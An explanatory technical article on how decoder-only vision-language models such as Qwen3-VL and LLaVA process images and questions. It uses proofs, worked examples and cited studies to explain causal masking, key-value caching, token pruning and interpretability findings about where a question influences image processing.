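# Token order, causal masking and question-dependent image encoding in decoder-only vision-language models

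## How a decoder-only vision-language model takes in an image and a question

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use them to answer questions about photographs, extract figures from scanned documents and operate software through screenshots. In many open models, including Alibaba's Qwen-VL family and the academic LLaVA models, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and an ordinary chatbot-style language model processes those vectors in the same sequence as the words. Engineers call this design "decoder-only" because a single stack of layers, the decoder, processes both the prompt and the answer from left to right.

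A user can put the image before or after the question. The two prompts ask the same thing to a person, but the model processes them differently because each position in the token sequence can use information only from itself and earlier positions. This rule largely determines whether, and at what point, the question can influence how the model processes the image.

### From pixels to image tokens

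In an example from *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-VL a photograph and the question "Is an adult chasing a child?" The model first cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. In the 2-billion-parameter version, each patch is 16 pixels on a side, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on multimodal search.

The patches go into the vision encoder. As the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains, this is a network of the SigLIP-2 type, which its developers had trained on images before they joined it to the language model. The encoder gives each patch a vector and updates it layer by layer, and in the usual design every patch can draw on every other patch, in both directions. In the standard design the encoder receives pixels and nothing else. It would produce exactly the same output if the question were about the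 colour of the grass. (Some models do feed text into the encoder, but they are departures from the standard plan.)

A small network called a connector then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the decoder uses. Qwen3-VL's connector merges each 2×2 block of neighbouring patches into one vector. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026), a study of how these models process printed text in images, reports that this vector has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter version. If that version also uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 1,536 × 1,536-pixel image gives 96 × 96 = 9,216 patches and, after merging, 48 × 48 = 2,304 vectors. Each vector takes up one position in the decoder's input, and these positions are the image tokens.

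*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the first LLaVA model, which used a much simpler connector. A single learned matrix $W$ multiplied the encoder's features $Z_v$ to give the image tokens $H_v = W Z_v$. Qwen3-VL uses a method called DeepStack, which also takes features from three levels inside the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three decoder layers. Image information therefore enters the decoder at several depths, but all of it comes from an encoder that has no access to the question.

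The question takes fewer steps to process than the image. The model splits it into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. The image and the question are now both sequences of vectors, so the model can join them into one sequence.

### One sequence in two possible orders

Abhinandan and colleagues counted tokens for Qwen3-VL-8B in 30 prompts from NaturalBench, a benchmark of image questions designed to elicit mistakes from models. The prompts averaged 2,305 image tokens and about 65 text tokens, so the image makes up roughly 97 percent of the prompt. The question accounts for about 27 of the text tokens. The other 38 or so are the system message (a standing instruction about how the assistant should behave) and the formatting marks of a chat.

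| Order | Sequence (approximate token counts) | Between the question and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Image-first | system message and formatting (38), image (2,305), question (27), answer | at most a few formatting tokens |
| Question-first | system message and formatting (38), question (27), image (2,305), answer | the whole image |

These orders have several names. Gan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, call image-first "prefix" and question-first "suffix", based on where the image sits. They treat these as the two ends of a range, since the image can also sit anywhere within the text. A fair comparison changes only the order. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, therefore keep the image, question, answer options and chat template fixed and move only the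 block of image tokens. Both prompts then have the same content and length, so any difference in the answers must come from the order.

### Attention and the causal mask

Qwen3-VL-8B has 36 decoder layers. Each layer outputs one vector for every position, called the position's hidden state. A layer's two main parts are attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network transforms each hidden state separately, and only attention moves information between positions.

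Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out the now standard form of attention in *Attention Is All You Need*. From the hidden state at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for what a position is looking for, the key for what it has on offer, and the value for what it hands over if there is a match. To update position $i$, the layer compares the query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each position $j$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

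$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k} + M_{ij}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k} + M_{im}\right)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $o_i$ is the output. The layer applies a linear map to $o_i$ and adds the result to the hidden state. Each layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Qwen3-VL-8B has 32 heads per layer.

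The term $M_{ij}$ is the causal mask, which equals 0 when $j \leq i$ and minus infinity when $j > i$. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get a weight of exactly zero and add nothing to the sum in the denominator. Suppose the second of three positions has scores of 1, 1 and 5 for the three keys. The mask reduces the third position's weight from about 96 percent to zero, and the first two positions get half each.

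Language models use this mask because they learn by predicting the next token, and a position that could attend to later tokens would have access to the answer. The Qwen3-VL decoder also applies the mask to image tokens, although an image has no next word to hide. The decoder's position codes mark each image token's row and column, but the mask follows the order of tokens in the sequence. Image tokens usually run row by row from the top left, so a patch at the top of the image, which attended to the bottom inside the encoder, can attend only to earlier patches in the decoder.

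In Google's Gemma 3, by contrast, the tokens of one image can attend to one another in both directions, according to Abhinandan and colleagues, who checked the code of both models. The image tokens still cannot attend to the text after the image. Some newer decoders also change the attention mechanism. *ReLoop-UME* lists 18 layers of linear attention and six of full attention in Qwen3.5-2B. Linear attention requires less computation because it avoids comparing every pair of positions.

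The last position of the prompt is the answer position. After the final layer, the model passes the hidden state there through its output vocabulary layer to get a probability for every possible next token. In the example, the relevant tokens are "Yes" and "No". Because the answer position comes last, the causal mask allows it to attend to the whole prompt. It can attend to the image and the question directly, and it can also use information that the positions in between have already gathered.

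### The key-value cache

The causal mask also saves a great deal of computation. Because no position depends on a later one, the keys and values already computed stay valid as the sequence grows. The model therefore processes the prompt once, stores the keys and values of every position at every layer, and reuses this key-value cache for each new answer token, computing new vectors only for that token.

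Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that in an image-first prompt, the image's cached keys and values are fixed before the model reaches the user's question. All later text has to use these same entries, which in effect stand in for the picture. If a follow-up question asks about the man on the left of a photograph, the model does not re-encode him. In a question-first prompt, the stored entries are just as fixed, but the model computes them after processing the question.

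### How image-first became the usual training format

The habit of putting the image before the text seems to come from captioning. A captioning model must have access to the image when it predicts the caption, so under a causal mask the image has to come first. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder on about three million image-caption pairs to produce a "visual prefix" for a language model whose weights they left unchanged. They tried prefixes of one, two and four vectors per image, all tiny by present standards, and two worked best. They noted that users could mix images and text in any order after training, but during training the image always preceded its caption. *BLIP-2* (2023) also put its image vectors before the text.

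Question answering, by contrast, allows either order, because the training signal comes from the answer, which follows both the image and the question. For the original LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues randomized whether the image or the question came first in the opening turn of each training conversation, and later turns contained only text. The original LLaVA therefore trained on both orders, although people often cite the LLaVA line as a typical case of image-first training.

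Later LLaVA training code ended this mixing by moving the image placeholder to the front of the user's message, wherever it originally stood. In *Seeing is Understanding* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues describe image-then-text as the conventional order for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and trace it to models such as DeepMind's Flamingo. Gan and colleagues add that image-first sequences still dominate pretraining data, and that the standard chat template for LLaVA-style models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face puts the image tokens before the text. Qwen3-VL's training data is more varied, since it includes web documents with interleaved text and pictures, but when its developers built long-document examples for text recognition, they put the page images first and the transcribed text after them.

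This history makes later comparisons harder to interpret. A current model may do badly on question-first prompts because of how attention works, or because it was trained on few of them.

### Four ways to look inside the model

Accuracy alone cannot settle where a question takes effect, so researchers also examine and alter the hidden states. Four methods come up repeatedly.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states, or on related vectors such as cached values, to test whether they contain some piece of information. For example, Liu, Kamath and colleagues trained one on the cached image values to separate foreground from background. Success like this shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

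The logit lens passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's output vocabulary layer, as if that state were the final one, and shows which words result. When Abhinandan and colleagues applied it to image tokens covering a sleeping cat, they got words such as "asleep" and "striped", though they caution that the method is approximate.

Attention knockout stops chosen positions from attending to others by adding minus infinity to the relevant scores, as the causal mask does. If the answers get worse, the model was using that link. If they do not, the information may still have arrived through other positions.

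Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding one from another run and checks whether the output changes. Gupta and Gandelsman patched hidden states from image-first runs into question-first runs, one depth at a time, to find the layers where the difference between the orders matters.

All four help establish at which positions and in which layers the question can change what the model does with the image. In the standard design, the question cannot affect the vision encoder, whichever order the user picks. Inside the decoder, the causal mask determines which positions the question can affect, and when the image comes first, those positions include none of the 2,305 image tokens.

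## Why image tokens placed before the question cannot depend on it

Suppose two people upload the same photograph to the same model. One asks whether an adult is chasing a child, and the other asks what colour the grass is. If the photograph comes before the question in both prompts, and any text before the photograph is the same, the decoder computes identical hidden states, keys and values for the image tokens in both cases. This follows from the causal mask, so further training cannot change it.

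### The proof

The causal mask sets each token's attention weights on later positions to exactly zero, so a question token can neither pass information to an earlier image token nor take a share of its attention.

Let $h_i^{(\ell)}$ be the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and let $h_i^{(0)}$ be the vector that enters the first layer. Suppose two prompts are identical through position $p$, the last image token, and have different questions after it. We show by induction on $\ell$ that $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the same in both prompts for every $i \leq p$ and every layer $\ell$.

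At the start, the vectors up to position $p$ come from the system message and the image. The vision encoder has no access to the question, so these vectors are the same in both prompts.

Now assume that the states up to position $p$ match after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes each position's query, key and value from that position's own state, so these match too. For an image token at position $i$, attention uses the query at $i$ and the keys and values at positions up to $i$, all of which match. The attention output is therefore the same. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately, so equal inputs give equal outputs, and the states match after layer $\ell + 1$. (Qwen3-VL also adds encoder features to the image tokens in its first three decoder layers, but these features are the same for both questions.)

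Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, a comparison of decoders with models that recompute attention in both directions for every new token, prove an equivalent statement:

$$\mathcal{D}(x_1, \ldots, x_n)_i = \mathcal{D}(x_1, \ldots, x_i)_i$$

A decoder $\mathcal{D}$ gives position $i$ the same state whether or not the sequence continues past it. An image-first model therefore encodes the image exactly as it would if no question followed.

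*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses causal masking as a constraint on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every hidden state with respect to every input. The derivative is zero whenever the input comes after the hidden state's position, so a question placed after the image has exactly zero effect on the image tokens' hidden states.

Adding layers does not let the question affect earlier image tokens, so a model with 36 layers is as limited in this respect as a model with one. Attention can pass information forward in several steps. For example, a question can affect a formatting token, which then affects the answer position. But every step goes from a position to a later one, so no chain of steps leads from the question back to the image.

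### A worked example with three numbers

Let each hidden state be a single number. Replace the learned attention weights with equal ones, leave out the feed-forward network, and let each layer add to a state the average of all states up to and including it:

$$x_i \rightarrow x_i + \text{mean}(x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

Suppose an image has two tokens with values 1 and 3, the question is one token with value 5 or 9, and a layer adds to each token the average of that token and all earlier ones. With the image first, the first image token becomes 1 + 1 = 2 and the second becomes 3 + (1 + 3)/2 = 5. Neither calculation uses the question's value. With the question first and a question value of 5, the image tokens become 1 + (5 + 1)/2 = 4 and 3 + (5 + 1 + 3)/3 = 6.

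| Order | Question | Image states after one layer | Image states after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-first | 5 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 8.5 |
| Image-first | 9 | 2 and 5 | 4 and 8.5 |
| Question-first | 5 | 4 and 6 | 11 and 12.67 |
| Question-first | 9 | 6 and 7.33 | 18 and 17.78 |

Ewer and colleagues use the same update in one of their proofs, with symbols instead of numbers. After two layers, their second position holds $(7x_1 + 9x_2)/4$, which doesn't depend on $x_3$, and their third holds $(23x_1 + 17x_2 + 32x_3)/18$. In the image-first example, the question is in the third position, and its state is 13 for question 5 and about 20.11 for question 9. The answer can therefore depend on both the image and the question, even though the image states are the same for both questions.

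### A direct check in Qwen3-VL

A proof about a formula applies to a real model only if the model's software implements that formula. Abhinandan and colleagues checked Qwen3-VL-8B by comparing its image-token hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ.

A question-first prompt and a prompt that puts the same question on both sides of the image are identical up to the end of the image. At layer 18, the cosine similarity between their image-token representations, averaged over images from the NaturalBench benchmark, was 1.000.

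They also gave the model one picture of a living room, with football on the television and a sleeping cat, and asked either "What sport is on TV?" or "What is the cat doing?" With the image first, the cosine similarity between the two sets of image states was 1.000 at every layer. They then used the logit lens to read the probabilities of cat words and sport words from the patches on the cat and the television, and these were the same for both questions. With the question first, both the states and the probabilities changed. One image is enough for this part of the check because the proof covers every image, and the measurement only has to show that the software applies the mask as described.

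When they compared the image-first prompt with the image shown alone, the average cosine was 0.91 rather than 1.000. The difference came from the system message at the start of the image-first prompt, which the image tokens can attend to, and not from the question. When they moved the image ahead of the system message, the cosine with the image alone was exactly 1.000, even though the question was still in the prompt.

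### Which changes let the question reach the image

The proof assumes four things: the question comes after the image, the vectors entering the decoder do not depend on the question, image tokens never attend to the question, and every other operation in a layer acts on each position separately. If any assumption fails, the image states can depend on the question. The three-number example shows several such cases after one layer.

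| Arrangement | Image states, question 5 | Image states, question 9 |
|---|---|---|
| System text with value 6, then image, then question | 4.5 and 6.33 | 4.5 and 6.33 |
| Image first, image tokens attend to one another in both directions | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Image first, prefix-LM mask | 4 and 6 | 5.33 and 7.33 |
| Image, question, then a second copy of the image (states of the second copy) | 3.5 and 5.6 | 4.5 and 6.4 |

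Text before the image, including earlier turns of a conversation, changes the image states, but the change is the same whatever question comes later. If someone asks about one photograph and then uploads another, the first question can affect how the model encodes the second photograph.

Ignoring this preceding context when reusing a screenshot's stored keys and values can sharply lower an agent's score. *Where and How to Prune* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites and phones through screenshots, tested two ways of reusing keys and values. When the new prompt began with exactly the same tokens as the old one, reuse did not lower the average score on the web-navigation benchmark Mind2Web (0.506, against 0.503 without reuse). When the software reused a screenshot's keys and values after a different beginning, the score fell to 0.239. The drop may not be due to words alone, because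 the context before a screenshot can also include earlier screenshots and actions.

Letting image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as Gemma 3 does, does not let them attend to a later question. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a visual-to-visual mask that lets an image token attend to later image tokens but not to later text. With this mask, the induction still works if it treats the whole image as one block, since no state in the block uses anything after its end. The paper's visual-to-textual mask instead blocks later image tokens and allows attention to later text, so image tokens can depend on the question.

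A prefix-LM mask opens both, because it lets all input positions attend to one another, but a smaller change is enough. *Seeing is Understanding* (Wang et al.) proposes a mask that sets $M_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ is an image token and $j$ is a question token, and leaves the rest of the causal mask unchanged. Both changes can alter accuracy as well as the hidden states, and the models that use them need separate treatment.

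If these masks make the image states depend on the first question, the stored keys and values are no longer a neutral encoding that suits every later question. The model has to compute the image states again to make them depend on a follow-up question. Ewer and colleagues analyze the extreme case, in which a model recomputes attention over the whole sequence for each new token. The computation per token then grows with the square of the sequence length, rather than in proportion to it as in an ordinary decoder with a cache.

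The proof assumes that the image vectors entering the decoder do not depend on the question, so it does not apply to a text-conditioned encoder. *QG-VTC* (2025), for example, describes a method that uses the question inside the vision encoder to select and compress image tokens. The causal mask cannot remove the dependence this creates.

Repeating the image after the question requires no change to the model. The first copy's states still don't depend on the question (2 and 5 in the example), but the second copy can attend to it. Abhinandan and colleagues tested such prompts and found that they could also improve accuracy.

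### Less obvious exceptions

Some models keep the causal mask but discard image tokens partway through the decoder to save computation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, FastV, in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*. After a chosen layer, FastV ranks the image tokens by the average attention each receives from all other tokens, including the question, and removes the lowest-ranked ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that removing half the image tokens after layer 2 did not reduce the average performance of a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model.

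Removing image tokens based on the question lets the question affect the remaining image states indirectly, even though no image token attends to it. Take the image-first example after one layer, when the image states are 2 and 5. If both tokens stay, the second averages over both and becomes 5 + 3.5 = 8.5 in the next layer. If the question leads the model to remove the first token, the second averages only over itself and becomes 5 + 5 = 10.

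FastV's ranking also counts attention from other image tokens, so the question only partly determines which image tokens are kept. *PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ties the choice more closely to the question. At the end of each of several stages, it ranks image tokens by how well their keys match the query of the last instruction token. In both methods, image states before the first removal cannot depend on the question, and later ones can depend on it only through which tokens remain.

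Methods that select image tokens by their relevance to the question can choose quite different tokens for different questions. *Raincheck* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied one such method to the first two questions of 48 conversations about images, keeping 30 percent of the tokens each time. On average, the selection for the first question left out 19.3 percent of the tokens chosen for the second in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 17.3 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. In one example, a question about the colour of a basketball led the method to drop the patch with a player's number, which was the subject of the next question. *Rethinking Token Reduction for Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods have to compress the image again for each new question or accept a selection that favours the first one.

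*Raincheck* shows that an image token can be computed after the question and still have no direct access to it. The system processes the leftover image tokens after the model has processed the question and begun its answer, but a separate rule stops them from attending to the question or the answer. Huang and colleagues also apply the system to Qwen3.5, whose linear-attention layers compress the sequence so far into a fixed-size state. In ordinary left-to-right processing, the induction covers these layers too, because the compressed state at an image token contains only what came before.

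The proof also applies to mixture-of-experts models that use token-choice routing. These models replace some feed-forward networks with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router decides which experts process each token. In token-choice routing, the router chooses each token's experts using only that token's state. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this preserves causality.

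In expert-choice routing, each expert selects the tokens with the highest scores. Suppose an expert can take two tokens, and three image tokens score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. A question token scoring 0.7 would displace the image token that scored 0.6, but one scoring 0.5 would not. That image token's state then depends on the question, even with a perfect causal mask, because the feed-forward step no longer processes each position independently.

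Language-model training provides evidence that networks can exploit this. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that, in a model with nine such layers and an average of 2 in 16 experts active per token, routing could in theory leak more than 50 bits of information per token about later tokens. In the paper's test on a 2-billion-parameter model, the training loss fell abnormally when experts chose from short chunks of 512 tokens, and shuffling the tokens removed the drop. The experiment did not measure image states, so it shows that the route exists but not how much information about a question would reach them.

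Designers have good reason to avoid this, since a model cannot rank its next word against words it has not yet generated. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) replaces the competition with a cutoff, so an expert takes a token if the token's score is high enough, regardless of the other tokens' scores. The proof holds again if the cutoff is fixed. Another workaround makes tokens from different sequences compete with each other, which keeps each sequence causal, but the result can depend on which other requests the server processes at the same time.

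The proof can also help interpret results that seem to contradict it. Kilian and colleagues found that their model assigned different amounts of computation to the same image under different prompts. Their model uses token-choice routing, so if its attention is also causal throughout, the prompts must have differed somewhere before the image.

Finally, computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In the 16-bit format FP16, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format cannot store 2049 and rounds it down each time, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) points out that a model that uses cached keys and values adds numbers in a different order from one that recomputes them, so mathematically equivalent runs can differ slightly. Batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, has a similar effect. Willison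 (2025) quotes work from the company Thinking Machines that identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason the same prompt can produce different outputs on a server.

A longer question could conceivably change how the software divides up the computation, and so change the last digits of an image state through rounding. The image state would then strictly depend on the question, but the image tokens would not gain usable information about what the question means. Researchers can measure the size of such rounding differences by running the same prompt under different batch sizes. If changing the question alters the image states by no more than this, the result does not count against the proof.

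### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the image states do not change with the question, not that they lack the information needed to answer it. In the three-number example, anyone who knows the rule can recover the original image values, 1 and 3, from the states 2 and 5. Real image states are much harder to analyse, but the model can still use them to answer questions that were not available when it computed them.

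Liu and colleagues tested this with the cached image values of LLaVA-OneVision 7B. One test used the RefCOCO dataset, where the task is to find the part of an image that a phrase describes. They processed the phrase separately from the image, then selected the image positions whose values best matched it. The best set of values scored 64.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct region, where 100 is perfect, compared with 59.6 for the vectors that entered the decoder. So the decoder had made the image easier to search by phrase without access to the phrase. However, 64.8 is the highest result across all layers and heads, and the test does not show that the model uses this information when it answers.

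Fixed early states also seem to be a handicap on some tasks. Ewer and colleagues constructed one called Count3, in which the model receives a list of $n$ whole numbers, counts the pairs $x_i$ and $x_j$ for which $x_i + x_j + x_n$ is divisible by $n$, and gives the count modulo $n$. The last number works somewhat like a question about the rest of the list. Ewer and colleagues show that a decoder with fixed-size vectors and limited numerical precision would need a number of layers that grows in proportion to the length of the list, while a model that can recompute every state after the last number arrives needs only a fixed number.

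This result depends on an unproved conjecture about how much time or memory any algorithm for Count3 requires. They found that Llama3-8B learned a simpler version with single numbers instead of pairs, but struggled with Count3 when they fine-tuned it with the same prompt format. Count3 is an imperfect comparison with a question about a photograph. The divisor $n$ changes every time the list gets longer, so the early positions lack $n$ as well as the last number. And many questions about images ask for something a general-purpose encoding could already contain, such as the colour of a car.

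Putting the question first allows the image states to depend on it, but the proof doesn't show that this must help. Whether the model uses the question well when processing the image depends on its training. Wang and colleagues also note that in a question-first prompt, the causal mask prevents the question tokens from attending to the image. In the example, the question's state after one layer is then 10 or 18, whatever the image contains. If the question is "What is he holding?", the model has to process "he" before it has any information about who is in the picture.

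## Where the question takes effect when the image comes first

When the image comes first, the word "he" in "What is he holding?" comes after every image token, so it can attend to the tokens that show the man and whatever is in his hand. The representations of the image tokens are the same whatever the question is. The question can only affect which of the image's stored keys later positions match, and so which values they take in.

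An image might have two tokens, one covering a television and one covering a cat, for which an attention head has stored values of 10 and 20. The question "What sport is on TV?" might produce a query that gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the head outputs 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. "What is the cat doing?" might reverse the weights, so the head outputs 19. The output depends on the question, but the stored values are 10 and 20 in both cases.

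This is selection, whereas re-encoding would change the 10 and the 20. A question can't bring out a detail that none of the stored values contains, because a head's output is a weighted average of those values. Selection is still quite powerful because every layer has its own keys and values. A question token could attend to the man in one layer and use that information to attend to an object near his hand in a later one.

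### What the stored image contains

The phrase-matching test in the previous section was one of six that Liu, Kamath and colleagues ran on the cached image values of three models. They used the same method to find all the pixels of a given class, such as "dog". They matched points between two images by finding each value's nearest neighbour in the other image. The table shows their results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B, where higher scores are better.

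| Test | Vectors entering the decoder | Best image values in the decoder | Original vision encoder, before multimodal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pixels of a named class (ImageNet-S) | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Matching points between two images (SPair-71K) | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Following an object through a video (DAVIS) | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The decoder improves on the vectors it receives in all three tests. It doesn't always make up for what multimodal training removed from the vision encoder, as the first row shows. As before, each decoder score is the best from any head and layer.

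The quality of the values varies with depth. In this 28-layer model, the average segmentation score peaks at layers 14 and 15 and then falls steeply, while the matching score rises sharply between layers 7 and 10 and then declines. Liu, Kamath and colleagues suggest that the later layers shift towards producing text. The question cannot cause the decline, because it comes after the image, though relevant text placed before the image did raise the scores slightly. By these measures, a question token that attends to the image in layer 25 draws on worse values than one that does so in layer 15.

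Some of the stored image keys even make the model's answers worse. Of its 112 sets of image keys, four per layer, 42 were nearly the same for every image. When Liu, Kamath and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to such keys in the last ten layers, the score on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking these keys in the early layers instead lowered the score to 65.1, so the early ones seem to be useful.

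Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, examined the hidden states instead of the values, using three measures: how evenly the states spread over different directions (matrix entropy), how many directions they vary in locally (intrinsic dimensionality), and the average angle between the changes that consecutive layers make to a token (trajectory curvature). Across LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models, all three measures settled early for image tokens but kept changing for text tokens.

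They then combined image states from an early layer with text states from a later one and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the captions kept almost the same meaning, with a similarity near 1.0, even when the two layers were far apart. When the text states were the outdated ones instead, the captions got worse as the gap grew.

This can be consistent with the rise and fall that Liu, Kamath and colleagues found. The three measures describe the overall shape of a set of vectors, which can stay steady while the detail that a particular head can extract changes. That detail may also be unnecessary for a caption.

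### Two stages of transfer to the question tokens

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) traced when question tokens take information from the image. They studied four LLaVA models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the later LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7b and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b. They used six types of question from GQA, a dataset of questions about real photographs, and included only questions that the model answered correctly. One example is "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?"

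The method was attention knockout. For each layer, they blocked one link, such as attention from the question tokens to the image, in a window of nine layers around it. They then measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before blocking and $p_2$ the probability after. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as −60 percent. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers:

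| Blocked attention | Where blocking matters | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From question tokens to image tokens | Layers 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| From question tokens to image tokens | Around layer 10 | About −21% in four question types, less in the other two |
| From the answer position to question tokens | Middle layers | Up to about −30%, depending on the question type |
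| From the answer position to image tokens | No clear layer range | Negligible, except for a slight fall in one question type |

To find out what information moved in each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the image tokens covering objects named in the question from the rest. Blocking the other tokens accounted for most of the first drop, and blocking the object tokens accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general features of the whole image and then features of the relevant objects. The result passes from the question tokens to the answer position in the middle layers. Around the same depth, the probability of the correct word, measured with the logit lens, rises from near zero to between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the question type.

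The question's influence is easiest to identify in the second stage. Zhang and colleagues found that when a question offered two options, such as whether a door is wood or metal, the correct option's tokens received much more image information at this stage than the wrong option's, which received almost none. This pattern held for questions about attributes and categories but not about spatial relations.

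The layer numbers are approximate, since "around layer 10" means blocking roughly layers 6 to 14. The two drops merged as the researchers widened the window. The stages also differ by model: the first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7b, and Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b showed only one visible drop until the researchers separated the object tokens from the rest. The reading of the first stage as "general features" is inferred from which tokens mattered. Tokens outside the named objects often outnumber those inside, so blocking them can also remove more of the image.

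A separate test supports the idea that most of the transfer happens early. Zhang and colleagues removed all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, and accuracy on six datasets stayed the same while inference time fell by about 40 percent. Before those layers, the question tokens or the answer position had already received the image information needed to answer.

### Direct and indirect routes to the answer

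Attention knockout can miss a route that the model normally uses. Abhinandan and colleagues point out that when they block the answer position from attending to the question, nearby formatting tokens can still relay information from the question. In their image-first test, the block lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. This drop measures what the direct link adds to the indirect ones, so it is weak evidence of how much the model needs the question.

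Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching to find out which route models use when nothing is blocked. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images with the same question but different answers. They copied the text-token states from one run into the other at every layer, so that the text tokens carried one answer and the image tokens the other.

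The main route to the answer depended on the task. When the model had to name an object in a natural photograph, 96.7 percent of its answers followed the image tokens, so the information had reached the answer position directly from them. For spatial relations between two objects, 91.4 percent followed the text tokens. For the position of a single object, all answers followed the image tokens when the pictures were simple coloured shapes, but 89.9 percent followed the text tokens when they were photographs.

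Knocking out the answer position's attention to the image did not reduce accuracy at naming objects, even though patching showed that the model normally used this route. The model could fall back on information in the text tokens, which may also explain the negligible effect in the last row of the LLaVA table. The questions in the LLaVA study may matter too, since three of the six types name the possible answers, and Salazar and colleagues found that listing possible answers in the prompt made object naming depend more on the text tokens.

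Models seem to differ here too. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares patching only the image tokens at one layer with patching every position. In LLaVA-family models and DeepSeek-Janus, patching only the image tokens produced 97 to 101 percent of the full effect. In Qwen2-VL it produced 70 percent, which suggests that more of the image information had already moved to the text tokens.

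When the model writes out its reasoning, each token it generates can also select information from the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting tasks. Preventing tokens after the question from attending to the image lowered accuracy when the model reasoned step by step. It had no observed effect when the model answered immediately, as long as the question tokens had been able to attend to the image.

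On synthetic scenes, Osaka and colleagues also replaced the image's keys and values with those of an edited scene, where changes to some objects' colours had changed the correct count. This moved the model's answers towards the edited scene's count if done before the model had written down the colours it needed, but had no observed effect if done afterwards. By then, the model may have been using the written words instead of the image, or its answer may already have been fixed.

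Ghosh and colleagues found a similar difference when they removed image tokens partway through the decoder. Early removal harmed single-token answers less than captions, and it harmed the final answer more when the model first wrote out a chain of reasoning. A long answer gives the model more chances to use the image, but the model also seems to need those chances to produce it.

### When the information is there but the answer is wrong

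A model can answer a question incorrectly even when its image values contain the answer. Liu, Kamath and colleagues showed this with the 234 Art Style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. Each question asks which of two pictures shares its style with a third. They averaged the image values of each picture and chose the candidate whose average was most similar to the third picture's. This method was right and the model's own answer was wrong in 33.3 percent of questions, while the reverse happened in 6.0 percent.

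Some of that third must be luck, since a random choice between two pictures is right half the time. The values and the model were both wrong in 12.9 percent of questions. If wrong guesses and lucky guesses were equally common, about 12.9 of the 33.3 percentage points were lucky, leaving roughly 20 percent of questions, which is still a large share. The figure was smaller in the other two tasks, at 18.5 percent for visual similarity and 7.5 percent for matching points. The researchers chose a comparison to suit each task, whereas the model has to work out from the question what to compare.

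Attention maps point to a related problem. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which people had marked the image region containing the evidence. In the deeper layers, models gave more attention to this region than to the rest of the image, even when they answered wrongly. The paper also improves accuracy by highlighting the region in the image and running the model again. The highlighting depends on the question, so besides improving selection, this method gives the vision encoder different pixels for different questions.

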